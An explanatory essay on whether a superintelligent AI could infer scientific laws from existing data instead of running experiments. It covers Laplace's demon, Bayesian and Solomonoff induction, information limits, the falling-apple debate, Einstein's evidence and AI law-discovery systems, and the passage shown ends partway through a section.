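# Could an AI that has mastered the known sciences replace physical experiments with computation? Inference, simulation and the physical limits on discovery

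## The question and the ideas it rests on

Scientists learn by both reasoning and measuring, and people who forecast the future of AI disagree about how far more reasoning could make up for less measuring. They are arguing about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task, including science. Suppose it has mastered every published theory and has access to all existing data, meaning every observation and experimental result recorded before it begins to reason. Could it compute most of what remains to be known, or would it have to wait for results from laboratories, telescopes and clinical trials?

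Both answers have defenders. The website If Anyone Builds It, a companion to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* that a good enough reasoner will often find the answer in existing observations. Kevin Kelly's *Thinkism*, in The Technium, uses its title as a dismissive name for the belief that intelligence alone can solve such problems. The Wolfram Institute's *Can AI Solve Science?* answers its title question with "inevitably and firmly no". But If Anyone Builds It concedes that even very fast thinkers must occasionally wait for a result, so the remaining dispute is about how often they must wait and for how long.

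### Three requests

Suppose someone asks an AI for a room-temperature superconductor, a cure for a disease and a theory of quantum gravity. Whether it could succeed without physical experiments is a different question in each case.

A superconductor carries electric current without resistance, and every confirmed example needs deep cold or enormous pressure. The relevant laws are not in doubt here. Quantum mechanics describes how electrons and atomic nuclei behave in a solid, so thinking means calculating: take a candidate arrangement of atoms, work out what its electrons will do, and repeat for a great many candidates. Physicists call this first-principles calculation, which is predicting a system's behaviour from the basic laws of physics without fitting to measurements of that system. The obstacle is the size of the computation. (A promising arrangement of atoms is also not yet a piece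 of wire. Somebody has to find out whether the material will form at all.)

The disease poses a different problem. The same laws govern the atoms in a liver cell, but nobody knows where all those atoms are, or has a complete account of which molecules act on which others when the cell malfunctions. An AI that knew the laws perfectly would still lack these facts. Thinking, in this case, means searching the medical literature in the hope that the missing facts follow from published results.

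General relativity describes gravity and quantum mechanics describes matter at small scales, but physicists have no confirmed theory of quantum gravity that joins them. To make progress by thinking, an AI would have to invent a theory and then find grounds to prefer it to its rivals. In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) suspect that current AI is heading away from this kind of work. Its most visible successes in physics are systems that predict accurately without supplying an explicit theory, and if that trend continues, they argue, AI may struggle to propose even one serious contender. Their judgement concerns where researchers have put their effort and sets no limit on what a superintelligence could do. They also point out that symmetry and simplicity have often guided physicists to a theory before any experiment tested it.

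### Laplace's intellect

The best-known picture of a mind that needs no experiments comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who published it in 1814. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (Laplace, 1902, English translation), he imagines an intelligence that knows, at one instant, all the forces of nature and the position of everything in it, and can analyse all of this mathematically. For such an intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", past or future.

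Others had the idea before Laplace. Van Strien (2014), in *On the origins and foundations of Laplacian determinism*, finds versions of it in Leibniz as early as 1702, later in Maupertuis, Boscovich, Condorcet and d'Holbach, and in a lecture that Laplace himself gave in 1773. Van Strien also shows that Laplace's stated reason for it was the philosophical principle that nothing happens without a cause, and that it did not come from the equations of mechanics. Laplace forgot to mention velocities, without which positions and forces do not determine the future. He also had no proof that the equations always have a single solution, because mathematicians worked out the relevant theorem only later.

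Laplace's imagined intellect is still useful because its powers can be considered separately. In *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) distinguish three powers that Laplace combined: knowing the true law by which a system changes, knowing its true starting state, and being able to calculate any later state arbitrarily fast. A different one is lacking for each of the three requests. The superconductor requires faster calculation, the cure requires knowledge of the body's state, and quantum gravity requires knowledge of the law.

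These shortages are not equally damaging. In some systems, a small error in the law can spoil a forecast even when computing power is unlimited. Frigg and colleagues describe a pond in which the fish population, as a fraction of the maximum, changes weekly. An apprentice believes that next week's fraction is 4*r*(1 − *r*), where *r* is this week's. The true law differs slightly, so his forecast for a single week is never off by more than 0.005. He has unlimited computing power, and he allows for his imprecise knowledge of the starting state by following 1,024 possible starting points instead of one. After four weeks, his spread of forecasts still overlaps fairly well with the spread the true law gives, but after eight weeks the two hardly overlap, and he confidently expects things that will not happen. A second apprentice, who knows the starting state no more precisely but has the right law,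 still gets sound probabilities.

Laplace thought the human mind would remain "infinitely removed" from the intellect he imagined, and he included it in a book on probability to explain why everyone else needs probabilities. A superintelligence would need them too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, mathematical studies since Laplace have shown that no intelligence inside a world like ours could have the computing power to predict that world's actual future. The AI in this question has incomplete information, and there is an exact theory of how to reason in that situation.

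### Hypotheses, priors and bits

A hypothesis is a statement about the world that may be true or false. Before counting a piece of evidence, a reasoner gives each hypothesis a probability, which statisticians call its prior. Bayes' rule then yields the new probabilities: multiply each prior by the probability that the evidence would have if that hypothesis were true, and divide by the total so that the results add up to one. In symbols, for hypothesis *H* and evidence *E*,

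P(*H* | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*) P(*H*) / Σ P(*E* | *H*ᵢ) P(*H*ᵢ),

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses under consideration. The rule bears the name of Thomas Bayes, though Laplace discovered it independently, as Bayesian Spectacles' *Laplace’s Demon* notes.

Laplace gives the example of an urn that holds two balls, each either white or black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back and draws again, and both draws are white. The urn must hold either one ball of each color or two white balls, and Laplace gives each hypothesis a starting probability of ½. The probability of drawing white twice is ¼ if the urn is mixed and 1 if both balls are white. Multiplying each by ½ gives ⅛ and ½, which add up to ⅝. Dividing each product by that total gives a probability of ⅕ that the urn is mixed and ⅘ that both balls are white.

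The result also depends on the prior. If mixed urns are nine times as common as all-white ones, the mixed urn is still more probable after the same two draws, at 9/13 against 4/13. More draws reduce the prior's influence, and ten white balls in a row would put the mixed urn below one per cent with either prior. But no number of draws can show whether the balls are ivory or wood. Both hypotheses give every sequence of colours the same probability, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds between them unchanged. Better reasoning about the colours can't settle the question, which requires a different measurement, such as weighing a ball.

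Information is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. Twenty such answers are enough to pick one hypothesis out of about a million equally likely ones, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Yudkowsky's essay *That Alien Message* states that one more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability.

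Suppose each hypothesis predicts a definite yes or no to a question, and the answer will be yes with probability *p*. A yes eliminates the share 1 − *p* of the probability and a no eliminates the share *p*, so the expected loss, averaged over both answers, is *p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p*, or 2*p*(1 − *p*). This reaches its maximum of ½ when *p* is ½. If *p* is 0.01, a yes eliminates 99 per cent of the probability, but the expected loss is only about 2 per cent.

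This ceiling looks generous because the existing data contain an enormous number of bits, and Yudkowsky thinks that human science comes nowhere near it. But only the bits that bear on the question count towards it. He grants that a repeated message adds nothing to the first copy, and that a bit with no correlation to a quantity carries no information about it. For example, a billion recorded colours would still not help distinguish the ivory from the wood.

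### Observation, experiment and simulation

An observation records what happens anyway. An experiment is a physical arrangement made to obtain a measurement that is not in the existing data. It often includes an intervention, which means setting a variable instead of watching what value it takes. Suppose hospital records show that people who take a certain vitamin live longer. The vitamin may be good for them, or healthier people may be more likely to buy vitamins. If the records contain no good measure of patients' earlier health, both explanations may fit the records equally well, however long anyone studies them. A trial that assigns the vitamin by coin toss breaks the link between earlier health and taking the vitamin.

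Luuk (2026) makes a similar distinction in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. He defines a system's accessible knowledge as whatever it can read with the permissions it starts with, which excludes anything it would need an instrument to learn.

Simulation belongs on the reading side of that line. A simulation is a computation that follows a model of a system step by step. It can produce new knowledge by revealing consequences of the model that nobody had noticed, and *If Anyone Builds It* points to AI systems that learned to pilot robots, sometimes in pure simulation. But if the modeller left out a force that matters, the output will not contain it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) says that simulations of a robotic laboratory can rule out many bad plans, by showing that a movement is impossible or that a process would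 exceed what the equipment can stand, but cannot establish that the scientific experiment will work. The same article notes that great advances have often depended on new ways of observing, such as the telescope, the microscope and DNA sequencing. Before the microscope, people had very little data about bacteria to reason from.

### Four questions

The original question now comes apart into four:

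1. Do the existing data already single out the unknown law?
2. Can the machine calculate the answer from laws already known?
3. If neither is enough, how many experiments remain?
4. How long must those experiments take?

A forecaster can be optimistic about one of these questions and pessimistic about another, and much of the argument over superintelligence and science arises because people are answering different ones. For example, two people may both be right if one is impressed by how little data Einstein needed, which concerns whether the data fit only one law, and the other points out that a biologist's intelligence doesn't make cells divide faster, which concerns how long an experiment takes.

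The later sections begin with what existing data can settle and what AI systems have so far worked out from existing material. They then turn to calculation from known laws and to models that learn from past experiments to predict new ones, followed by how many experiments remain and how long they take. The sections after that cover the physical limits set by the speed of light and by the second law of thermodynamics, which governs the heat that computers must give off when they erase information.

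### Two meanings of "speed-of-light limit"

Someone who warns that discovery will run into a "speed-of-light limit" may be making a claim about physics or using a figure of speech.

Taken literally, the limit is that no signal travels faster than light. This matters for Laplace's intellect because physicists in his day knew of no such limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who stays outdoors because a bright star has caught her eye. A month earlier, the starlight was still outside the solar system, so a complete description of the solar system at that time would not have determined what she did. Determining what happens here over the next month requires the state of everything within one light-month. Information from that distance takes a month to arrive, so a predictor here could not have the complete state until the month was over.

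A "speed-of-light limit" is a figurative name for the fastest rate at which discovery could go, however intelligent the discoverer. *If Anyone Builds It* illustrates the idea with a three-hour shopping trip, two hours of it on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to twelve minutes, but the shopping still takes an hour, so the whole trip is only two and a half times as fast.

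Luuk finds a floor of this kind by simulation. His artificial agents test hypotheses one after another, and the more intelligent an agent is, the more often it picks the most productive hypothesis available instead of picking at random. An agent that always chose the best hypothesis finished in 9.4 units of time when each test took one unit, and in 902 when each test took a hundred. The result depends on Luuk's explicit assumption that a test takes equally long whoever designs it. If Anyone Builds It rejects this assumption, arguing that a better mind would find a quicker test that is just as reliable, run many cheap tests in parallel, or combine several into one and separate the results afterwards.

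The two limits can differ enormously in size. Light crosses a ten-metre laboratory in about 33 billionths of a second, while a human cell growing in a dish typically takes about a day to divide.

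## How much the existing data can settle

The boldest case for getting answers out of existing data is Yudkowsky's 2008 short story *That Alien Message*. It is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand has the potential of an Einstein. One night the stars begin to flicker. Every second one star brightens or dims by a factor of exactly 256, and astronomers record the changes as binary digits. After about a month and a half they have 4,194,304 digits, or half a megabyte, which is less than most phone photographs.

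The digits come in groups of 32. Each group closely resembles the next one and also the one 512 places further on, so people arrange them as a grid with 512 columns and 256 rows. After years of analysis, people have two leading theories. One treats the grid as a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. The other treats it as a cellular automaton, a pattern whose cells change step by step according to a fixed rule. Ten years later a second grid arrives, and its first 128 digits show that the objects have moved slightly and that none of the leading automaton theories fits. The third grid is the first to show how the movement changes, and people have to revise the equations heavily. The fifth grid looks almost exactly as they expect.

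Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. He claims that a Bayesian superintelligence watching through a webcam would have general relativity "under direct consideration" by the third frame of a falling apple, the first frame at which acceleration could be detected, though it might rank the theory below Newton's. He thinks it might guess the theory from the first frame if it could see how a blade of grass bends. He finds this plausible because mathematicians don't wait for data, and Riemann invented his curved geometries before Einstein had a use for them.

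The story also supports a more modest moral, that a little new data can settle a question that long thought could not. A civilization full of geniuses thought for ten years without being able to choose between its two best theories, then settled the matter with 128 digits of new data, about two minutes' worth.

### The ideal reasoner

Yudkowsky grants that one more bit can be expected to halve the remaining probability at best, but he thinks this limit is so high that it hardly matters. He uses Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff described in 1964, to show how high it is.

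The method treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about where the data came from. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, sets out the recipe. A program that is ℓ bits long gets a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves it. Programs that fail to reproduce the data so far drop out. If *x* stands for the data so far, the probability that the next digit is a 1 is

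P(1 | *x*) = λ(*x*1) / λ(*x*), where λ(*x*) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(ρ)).

The sum runs over every program ρ whose output begins with *x*, except those formed by adding digits to a shorter such program.

Suppose the data so far are ten zeros. In an ordinary programming language, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. If the first program is 20 bits shorter, its weight is about a million times greater.

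An ideal reasoner of this kind learns simple worlds easily. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a limit on its total error when a sequence of digits follows a fixed rule. The error at each step is one minus the probability that the reasoner gave to the digit that came next. The sum of these errors never exceeds *K* ln 2, where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sequence. If *K* is 1,000, the sum is at most 693, so the reasoner will favour the wrong digit fewer than 1,400 times, even if the sequence never ends.

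This is good support for Yudkowsky's optimism, with two reservations. First, *K* is the length of the shortest program for everything the webcam records. That program has to describe the apple, the lighting and the camera as well as the laws of physics, and the laws may be the shortest part. Second, the theorem is about predicting more data from the same source. A reasoner could learn to predict falling apples almost perfectly and still have no grounds for choosing between two theories that make the same predictions about apples.

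No computer can carry out the method exactly. Some programs run forever without printing anything further, and no general procedure can identify them all in advance, so no procedure can complete the sum. According to *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015), a computer can still approximate the answer as closely as desired by continuing without limit. However, there is no way to calculate how close the approximation is at any point.

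A more general obstacle is that every predictor a computer can run, however intelligent, fails on some sequence that follows a definite rule. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) presents a version of the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument for this. For any such predictor, we can build a sequence of 0s and 1s by repeatedly computing its probabilities for the next digit and writing down the less likely one, or either one if they are equally likely. A computer can generate this sequence, so it follows a definite rule, but the predictor never gives the correct next digit more than an even chance.

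The choice of programming language causes a further difficulty, because a program's length depends on the language. Neth points out that in a suitably odd language, "ten zeros and then ones" has a shorter program than "zeros for ever", so after ten zeros the method expects a one. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a result by Leike and Hutter that any way of behaving counts as optimal for some choice of machine. The usual answer is that predictions based on different languages converge as data accumulate, but three frames are very little data. Neth also shows that the approximations a computer could run do not always converge.

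According to Sterkenburg, the prevailing view among Bayesians is that no prior is universal and that every learning method relies on assumptions that suit some worlds and fail in others. A superintelligence would need such assumptions too, but if it had mastered human science, it would have far better ones than a method that starts from nothing.

### What computing can add to data

Information theory provides a second limit, which does not depend on a choice of language. Let *W* be whatever the reasoner wants to know about the world, and *D* the data. Their mutual information, I(*W*;*D*), is the average number of bits by which seeing *D* reduces uncertainty about *W*. Now let *C* be anything that a computer works out from *D* alone. The data processing inequality states that

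I(*W*;*C*) ≤ I(*W*;*D*).

If someone tosses a coin in a closed room and a witness who is right nine times out of ten reports the result, the report carries about 0.53 bits of information about the toss. A computer can copy the report a million times or run it through any program, but the output will carry no more information about the toss than the report did. A second witness, equally reliable and making independent mistakes, raises the total to about 0.74 bits, because the second report comes from observing the toss rather than from the first report.

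The inequality therefore implies that a simulation or chain of reasoning, however long or large, cannot supply facts about the world that were missing from both the data and the knowledge built into the program. It doesn't limit how much unnoticed information the existing data might contain, or account for how difficult that information is to extract.

An important reply is based on the computation this requires. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) consider intercepted coded messages. By the standard measure, these contain as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text does, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decode them. Anyone else learns almost nothing until somebody breaks the code. Xu and colleagues therefore define usable information as how much the data improve the predictions of a reasoner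 restricted to a given set of methods. Computation can increase usable information, so the data processing inequality does not apply to it.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, go further and separate the part of the data that a reasoner with limited computing time can learn from the part that looks random to it. They consider the programs that can model the data within a fixed time limit, and choose the one that minimizes the sum of its own length and the average number of bits needed to record the data using it. That program's length is the "epiplexity", a measure of learnable structure, and the remaining bits are the apparent randomness.

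Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the behaviour of cellular automata, each a row of 64 cells. At each step, a fixed rule sets each cell according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. The models were given the starting row and had to predict the row after 48 steps. Under rule 15, which gives a repetitive pattern, they quickly learned everything there was to learn. Under rule 30 they made no progress, although the starting row determines the result. Under rule 54 they improved slowly but steadily as they received more computing power. A reasoner with unlimited computing power who knew the rule and the starting row would learn nothing from the final row in any of the three cases.

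Another of their experiments more closely resembles a scientist's work of inferring hidden causes from visible effects. They ran rule 30 for only four steps and hid some of the starting cells from the model, which had to allow for every way of filling them in. The computing needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as it would if the model were trying every combination. At that rate, a machine a million times as powerful could handle about 20 more hidden cells.

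So Yudkowsky is right that existing data can contain far more than people have extracted, and a superintelligence may be able to extract some of it. But that does not help when the data lack the needed information. Xu and colleagues prove that if the data are independent of what is being predicted, they contain no usable information for any reasoner. Finzi and colleagues find, from the regular way models improve with data and computing, that the learnable structure levels off at a value set by the size of the dataset.

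### Three frames of an apple

In 2023 the computational physicist who blogs as titotal discussed the webcam example in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* Titotal reads the claim more strongly than Yudkowsky worded it, taking it to mean that the AI would give Newton's law of gravity a high probability after three frames, and would consider general relativity fairly likely after one frame of an apple and one of grass.

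titotal grants a good deal at the outset. Two frames of an apple that has turned slightly could reveal solid objects in three dimensions, because marks near the middle shift further than marks near the edge. Three frames could suggest acceleration. After that the gains shrink quickly, and the twenty-first frame adds little to the first twenty. A 400-megapixel photograph from a pitch-black room with the lens cap on is not much more informative than one from a Game Boy camera.

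Newton's law says that all masses attract one another. Two apples that fall side by side do not visibly approach each other, so the video seems to count against the law. titotal calculates the attraction between two apples of 0.1 kg, half a metre apart, but some of the post's figures need correcting. The force is

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1)/0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons.

Dividing the force by 0.1 kg gives each apple an acceleration of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s², more than ten times the figure in titotal's post. Each apple moves about 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds, compared with a tenth of a nanometre in the post. Alone in empty space, the apples would collide after about 30 hours, rather than the post's five days.

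None of this would let a webcam detect the attraction. If the picture is a metre wide and 1,000 pixels across, 1.3 nanometres is about a millionth of a pixel. A falling apple is also in view for less than ten seconds, and in half a second each apple would move towards the other by about 3 per cent of the width of an atom. By titotal's estimate, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, more than seven billion times the gravitational attraction between the two apples.

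An AI could cancel out random errors, such as the effect of wind, by averaging over a vast number of videos, but this wouldn't remove an error that is the same in every video. titotal gives the example of two apples side by side, which may alter the flow of air in a way that draws them slightly together. Henry Cavendish got round the problem in the 1790s by building an apparatus with a 160 kg ball, a delicate torsion balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts, the kind of experiment that titotal says nobody carries out by accident.

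The apples' acceleration also has rival explanations. The camera might be on a spaceship that is speeding up, or the ground might exert a constant force on everything. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. Even a reasoner who accepted such an object would have to discover how its pull changes with distance. Over a fall of one metre, gravity strengthens by about three parts in ten million under an inverse-square law and about five under an inverse-cube law, a difference too small for any webcam to measure.

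titotal ends with a trick. The post's pictures of an apple and of grass were both computer graphics, and the software behind them contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. An AI that confidently inferred general relativity from them would have been wrong about how they came to exist.

### Having a hypothesis and having grounds for it

Yudkowsky could answer that he wrote only that general relativity would be under consideration, not that the reasoner would be confident in it. This weaker claim is true of a Solomonoff reasoner before it sees the first frame, because it starts by considering every computable theory.

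Three webcam frames of a falling apple cannot distinguish general relativity from Newton's theory. Near the Earth's surface, Einstein's theory alters Newton's predictions by roughly one part in a billion, or about a nanometre in a one-metre fall, which is too small for a webcam to detect. If an observer thought Newton's theory a million times more probable before seeing the frames, they should think the same afterwards.

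A hypothesis can help a reasoner decide what to look for even when there are no grounds for believing it yet. A reasoner that already had Einstein's equations would know which measurements could test them, and could search the existing data for those measurements. An astronomer's notebook might contain them, though a video of an apple would not. titotal concedes that no real AI would have as little data as the one in the example. An AI with access to all published science would also have the astronomers' notebooks.

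### What Einstein had to work with

General relativity is the usual example of a theory that came mostly from thought. *If Anyone Builds It* praises Einstein for deducing it "from so little data", though that data was very different from three video frames of an apple.

First, the speed of light appeared to be the same for every observer. This followed from James Clerk Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism if they held for everyone. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley also compared light travelling in perpendicular directions and did not find the difference expected from the Earth's motion. Second, all materials fall at the same rate, which Loránd Eötvös had checked with a torsion balance to about one part in twenty million by 1889. This is also why titotal's camera cannot be used to determine whether it is on a planet or on an accelerating spaceship. Einstein took that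 as a clue to the nature of gravity, while titotal takes it as an obstacle to deducing anything. Both are right, because a fact can suggest a theory without confirming it.

These two facts did not single out general relativity, because a rival theory of gravity that Gunnar Nordström published in 1913 also fitted both. Mercury's orbit counted against Nordström's theory. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves slowly around the Sun, and after astronomers had allowed for the pull of the other planets, a small part of this movement remained unexplained. titotal gives it as 38 arcseconds a century, which was Urbain Le Verrier's estimate in 1859. The usual figure, from Simon Newcomb's later analysis, is 43 arcseconds a century, or about a hundredth of a degree. In Nordström's theory, the orbit turns slightly the wrong way. In November 1915 Einstein calculated the unexplained part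 from his new theory and got 43 arcseconds.

If the unexplained movement could have been anything from 0 to 100 arcseconds, and astronomers knew it to within about one either way, the measurement carried fewer than six bits of information. A single webcam frame of 1,280 by 720 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, holds about 22 million. Yet those six bits were more useful to Einstein than any number of apple videos, and they took generations of astronomers with telescopes to collect. Yudkowsky is right that a great mind can infer a lot from a little data, but it has to be the right data, as titotal argues.

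### What the eclipse added

Einstein's theory went eight years without a test on new data, until Frank Dyson and Arthur Eddington photographed stars near the Sun during the total eclipse of 1919 and measured how far the Sun bent their light. According to the *If Anyone Builds It* website, this "eight-year wait didn't block any real scientific progress", because Mercury's orbit had already validated the theory.

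The website's figure of eight years is wrong for general relativity. In 1911, eight years before the eclipse test, Einstein published a prediction that starlight grazing the Sun would bend by 0.83 arcseconds, but he did not complete the theory until November 1915. The completed theory gave about twice as much bending, roughly 1.75 arcseconds, and the eclipse came three and a half years later, on 29 May 1919. An earlier test might even have done harm. A German expedition went to Crimea to measure the bending in August 1914, but the outbreak of war stopped it. Good photographs would have contradicted Einstein's prediction at the time. He corrected it without any measurement of starlight, which supports the website's larger point better than the eight years do.

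The website also overstates the match by saying that the results accorded "precisely" with the theory. The best photographs, from Sobral in Brazil, gave 1.98 arcseconds with a stated uncertainty of 0.12, and those from Príncipe gave 1.61 with an uncertainty of 0.30. A second instrument at Sobral gave a value close to the smaller prediction, but its images were blurred and the astronomers discounted that value. The eclipse showed that light bends, and that the larger prediction was much nearer the truth than the smaller one.

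The wait did not stop theorists from working. Karl Schwarzschild found the solution that now describes black holes within weeks of Einstein finishing general relativity. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916 and applied the theory to the whole universe in 1917.

The website's argument rests on the value of old evidence. It calls the rule that only new observations count a "crutch" for a civilization with hindsight bias and cheating scientists. Under Bayes' rule, the date of an observation indeed doesn't affect its weight. Old evidence is weaker if the theorist could have adjusted the theory to fit it, but general relativity had no adjustable number that would turn a wrong answer for Mercury into 43 arcseconds. Einstein did, however, use Mercury to judge his drafts. In 1913 he and Michele Besso calculated the shift in Mercury's orbit from an earlier version of the theory and got 18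 arcseconds.

This hardly weakens the evidence when there are only a handful of drafts, but it could weaken it a great deal when an AI generates millions of theories. If a million candidates gave values spread evenly between 0 and 100 arcseconds, about 20,000 would land within one arcsecond of 43 by luck. In Yudkowsky's story, the scientists show fresh students only the first 32 rows of a grid and see how well their theories predict the other 224. An AI could likewise hide part of the existing data from itself while it looked for a theory. That would guard against lucky fits, but it could only test theories on the kinds of measurement that someone has already made.

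The claim that physicists lost nothing from the wait is therefore nearly right for Einstein's theory, but it understates the importance of the eclipse. Mercury's orbit had other explanations. In 1906 Hugo von Seeliger had attributed the anomaly in the orbit to dust near the Sun, choosing the amount of dust to fit the observations. The gravity of so little dust would not bend starlight noticeably, so the eclipse gave physicists a reason independent of Mercury to prefer Einstein's theory.

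### Theories that agree about everything so far

Physicists who want a quantum theory of gravity have no anomaly like Mercury's 43 arcseconds to guide them. String theory describes particles as tiny vibrating strings, and loop quantum gravity builds space out of discrete units. Supporters of each theory want it to reproduce general relativity and ordinary quantum mechanics everywhere those have been tested. The theories should differ clearly only near the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres. Probing that scale directly would take about a million billion times the energy of today's largest collider. At ordinary distances, the expected quantum correction to gravity is roughly the square of the Planck length divided by the square of the distance. For two objects a millimetre apart, that is about one part in 10⁶³.

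Some candidate theories can be eliminated without new experiments. A superintelligence might prove that one is inconsistent or cannot reproduce the known particles. Existing observations have also eliminated a few. In 2009 the Fermi space telescope recorded a burst of gamma rays that had travelled for about seven billion years, and a very energetic photon arrived within a second of much lower-energy ones. That ruled out the simplest theories in which the speed of light depends on its energy.

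Existing data do not settle whether gravity obeys quantum mechanics. In 2017 two groups of physicists proposed putting each of two tiny masses into a superposition, a quantum state that combines two positions, and letting them influence each other only through gravity. The masses should become entangled if gravity is a quantum force, but not if it is classical. Entanglement would link their states in a way no classical force could produce. The experiment is extremely hard, because the lightest object whose gravity anyone has measured is vastly heavier than the heaviest that anyone has put into a superposition. Most physicists expect entanglement for theoretical reasons, but those reasons belong to the prior. The existing data are practically as probable if gravity is classical as if it is quantum.

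## What AI systems have worked out from material already in hand

Even when existing data are enough to single out a law, a person or machine still has to find it. Researchers usually test machines on known laws so that they can check the answer, but someone who knows the answer can unintentionally build part of it into the machine.

### Equations from a pendulum

The best-known early test, described in *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data* (Schmidt and Lipson, 2009), used ordinary teaching equipment: weights sliding on an air track between springs, a pendulum, and a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from another and the motion can become chaotic. Schmidt and Lipson recorded positions with motion-tracking software and used them to calculate velocities and accelerations.

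Their program then searched through possible equations, a method called symbolic regression. The search starts with random combinations of the variables, constants, arithmetic operations, sines and cosines. It keeps the equations that score well, then recombines and alters them to make new ones.

Scoring the equations is the difficult part. Physicists often look for quantities that stay constant while others change, such as energy, but countless useless expressions also stay constant. For example, sin²*x* + cos²*x* equals 1 for any *x*. Schmidt and Lipson therefore counted an equation as good only if it predicted how fast one variable changes relative to another.

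The program found the energy laws of these systems from positions and velocities. Schmidt and Lipson wrote that it did this "without any prior knowledge about physics". On 32 processor cores, the search took a few minutes for the simplest system and at least 30 hours for the double pendulum. When the search could reuse terms from simpler systems, the double pendulum took seven or eight hours.

People had nevertheless made several choices for the program. The variables they supplied largely determined the kind of law it found. From positions alone, it found the circle in which a pendulum swings, while velocities led to energy laws and accelerations to equations of motion. The program also produced about ten candidate equations each time, and a person picked the final one. The choice of recordings mattered too. Given only fast, chaotic swings of a double pendulum, the program settled on the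 conservation of angular momentum, which is roughly true when the pendulum moves so fast that gravity hardly matters, but not otherwise. It found the exact energy law after Schmidt and Lipson added recordings of slow swings.

Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, made a more serious objection. They showed that the published scoring formula gives every candidate the same score in systems with more than two variables, so the program can hardly have used it as printed. They then worked out what it probably did use. For a moving part with position *x*, velocity *v* and acceleration *a*, a candidate *f* scores well if

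*a* ∂*f*/∂*v* + *v* ∂*f*/∂*x* ≈ 0.

This condition follows from Hamilton's equations, a nineteenth-century reformulation of Newton's mechanics. With only one moving part, it means only that *f* stays constant, which is a weak assumption. With several parts it is stricter, because the two terms must cancel for one part taken alone. Energy can satisfy the stricter condition, but total momentum does not, even though it also stays constant when no outside force acts. With a minus sign in place of the plus, the condition can become Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration.

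Hillar and Sommer concluded that the claim that the program used no prior physics appears to be false. *Science*, which had published the original article, rejected their comment. Their short algebraic proof that the printed formula cannot work is correct, but they inferred what the program actually used.

### Inventing mass

Schmidt and Lipson's program started with suitable variables. It is harder to invent them, as people once had to invent the concept of mass. *AI-Newton* (Fang, Jian and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that attempts this.

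AI-Newton worked from 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs and sloping planes. For each one, it received the objects involved, their geometry, the experimental settings, and noisy records of the objects' positions over time. The records contained no mention of mass, force or energy.

AI-Newton looks for regularities in one experiment and names any that seem useful elsewhere. If it hangs different balls from the same spring, the spring stretches by different amounts, and the system can record the stretch as a property of the ball, which physicists call mass. When a law holds in several experiments but fails in a new one, the system tries adding a simple term to it. For example, the total energy of motion stays the same when balls bounce off each other, but not when a spring is attached. Adding a term for the stretched spring makes the law hold again, and further terms for gravity eventually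 produce the full law of conservation of energy.

On average, AI-Newton defined about 90 concepts and 50 general laws within 1,200 rounds of analysis. The laws included Newton's second law, the conservation of energy and the law of gravitation. Removing some of the experiments at random did not prevent the important discoveries, though it changed how long they took.

This is a bigger achievement than finding one equation for one pendulum, but the designers still supplied a good deal. They labelled the objects as balls and springs. They limited the system to algebra and rates of change, which are enough for Newton's mechanics, and programmed it to treat any conserved quantity as a promising concept. They also generated its data by solving Newton's equations and adding random errors. The only forces they included were the pull of springs, gravity near the ground and gravity between celestial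 bodies. They left out friction, which brings real carts to a stop.

AI-Newton sometimes defined mass by how far a ball stretches a spring and sometimes by how fast the ball bounces on it. The system found that the two values always agreed and kept only one. Their agreement is the reason all materials fall at the same rate, and it gave Einstein a clue to his theory of gravity. A program that removes duplicates in this way would have discarded that clue.

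### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

AI-Newton and Schmidt and Lipson's program both search for equations. Today's language models instead learn by predicting the next piece of a text. Some people hope that a model that predicts well enough will also have learned the underlying laws, much as Kepler's description of the planets' orbits helped Newton find his.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this on simulated planetary orbits. They used Newton's laws to simulate ten million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and wrote the positions of the planets and their star as sequences of coordinates. They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict what came next in each sequence. The model had 109 million adjustable parameters, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent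 of the variation in position in solar systems it had never seen.

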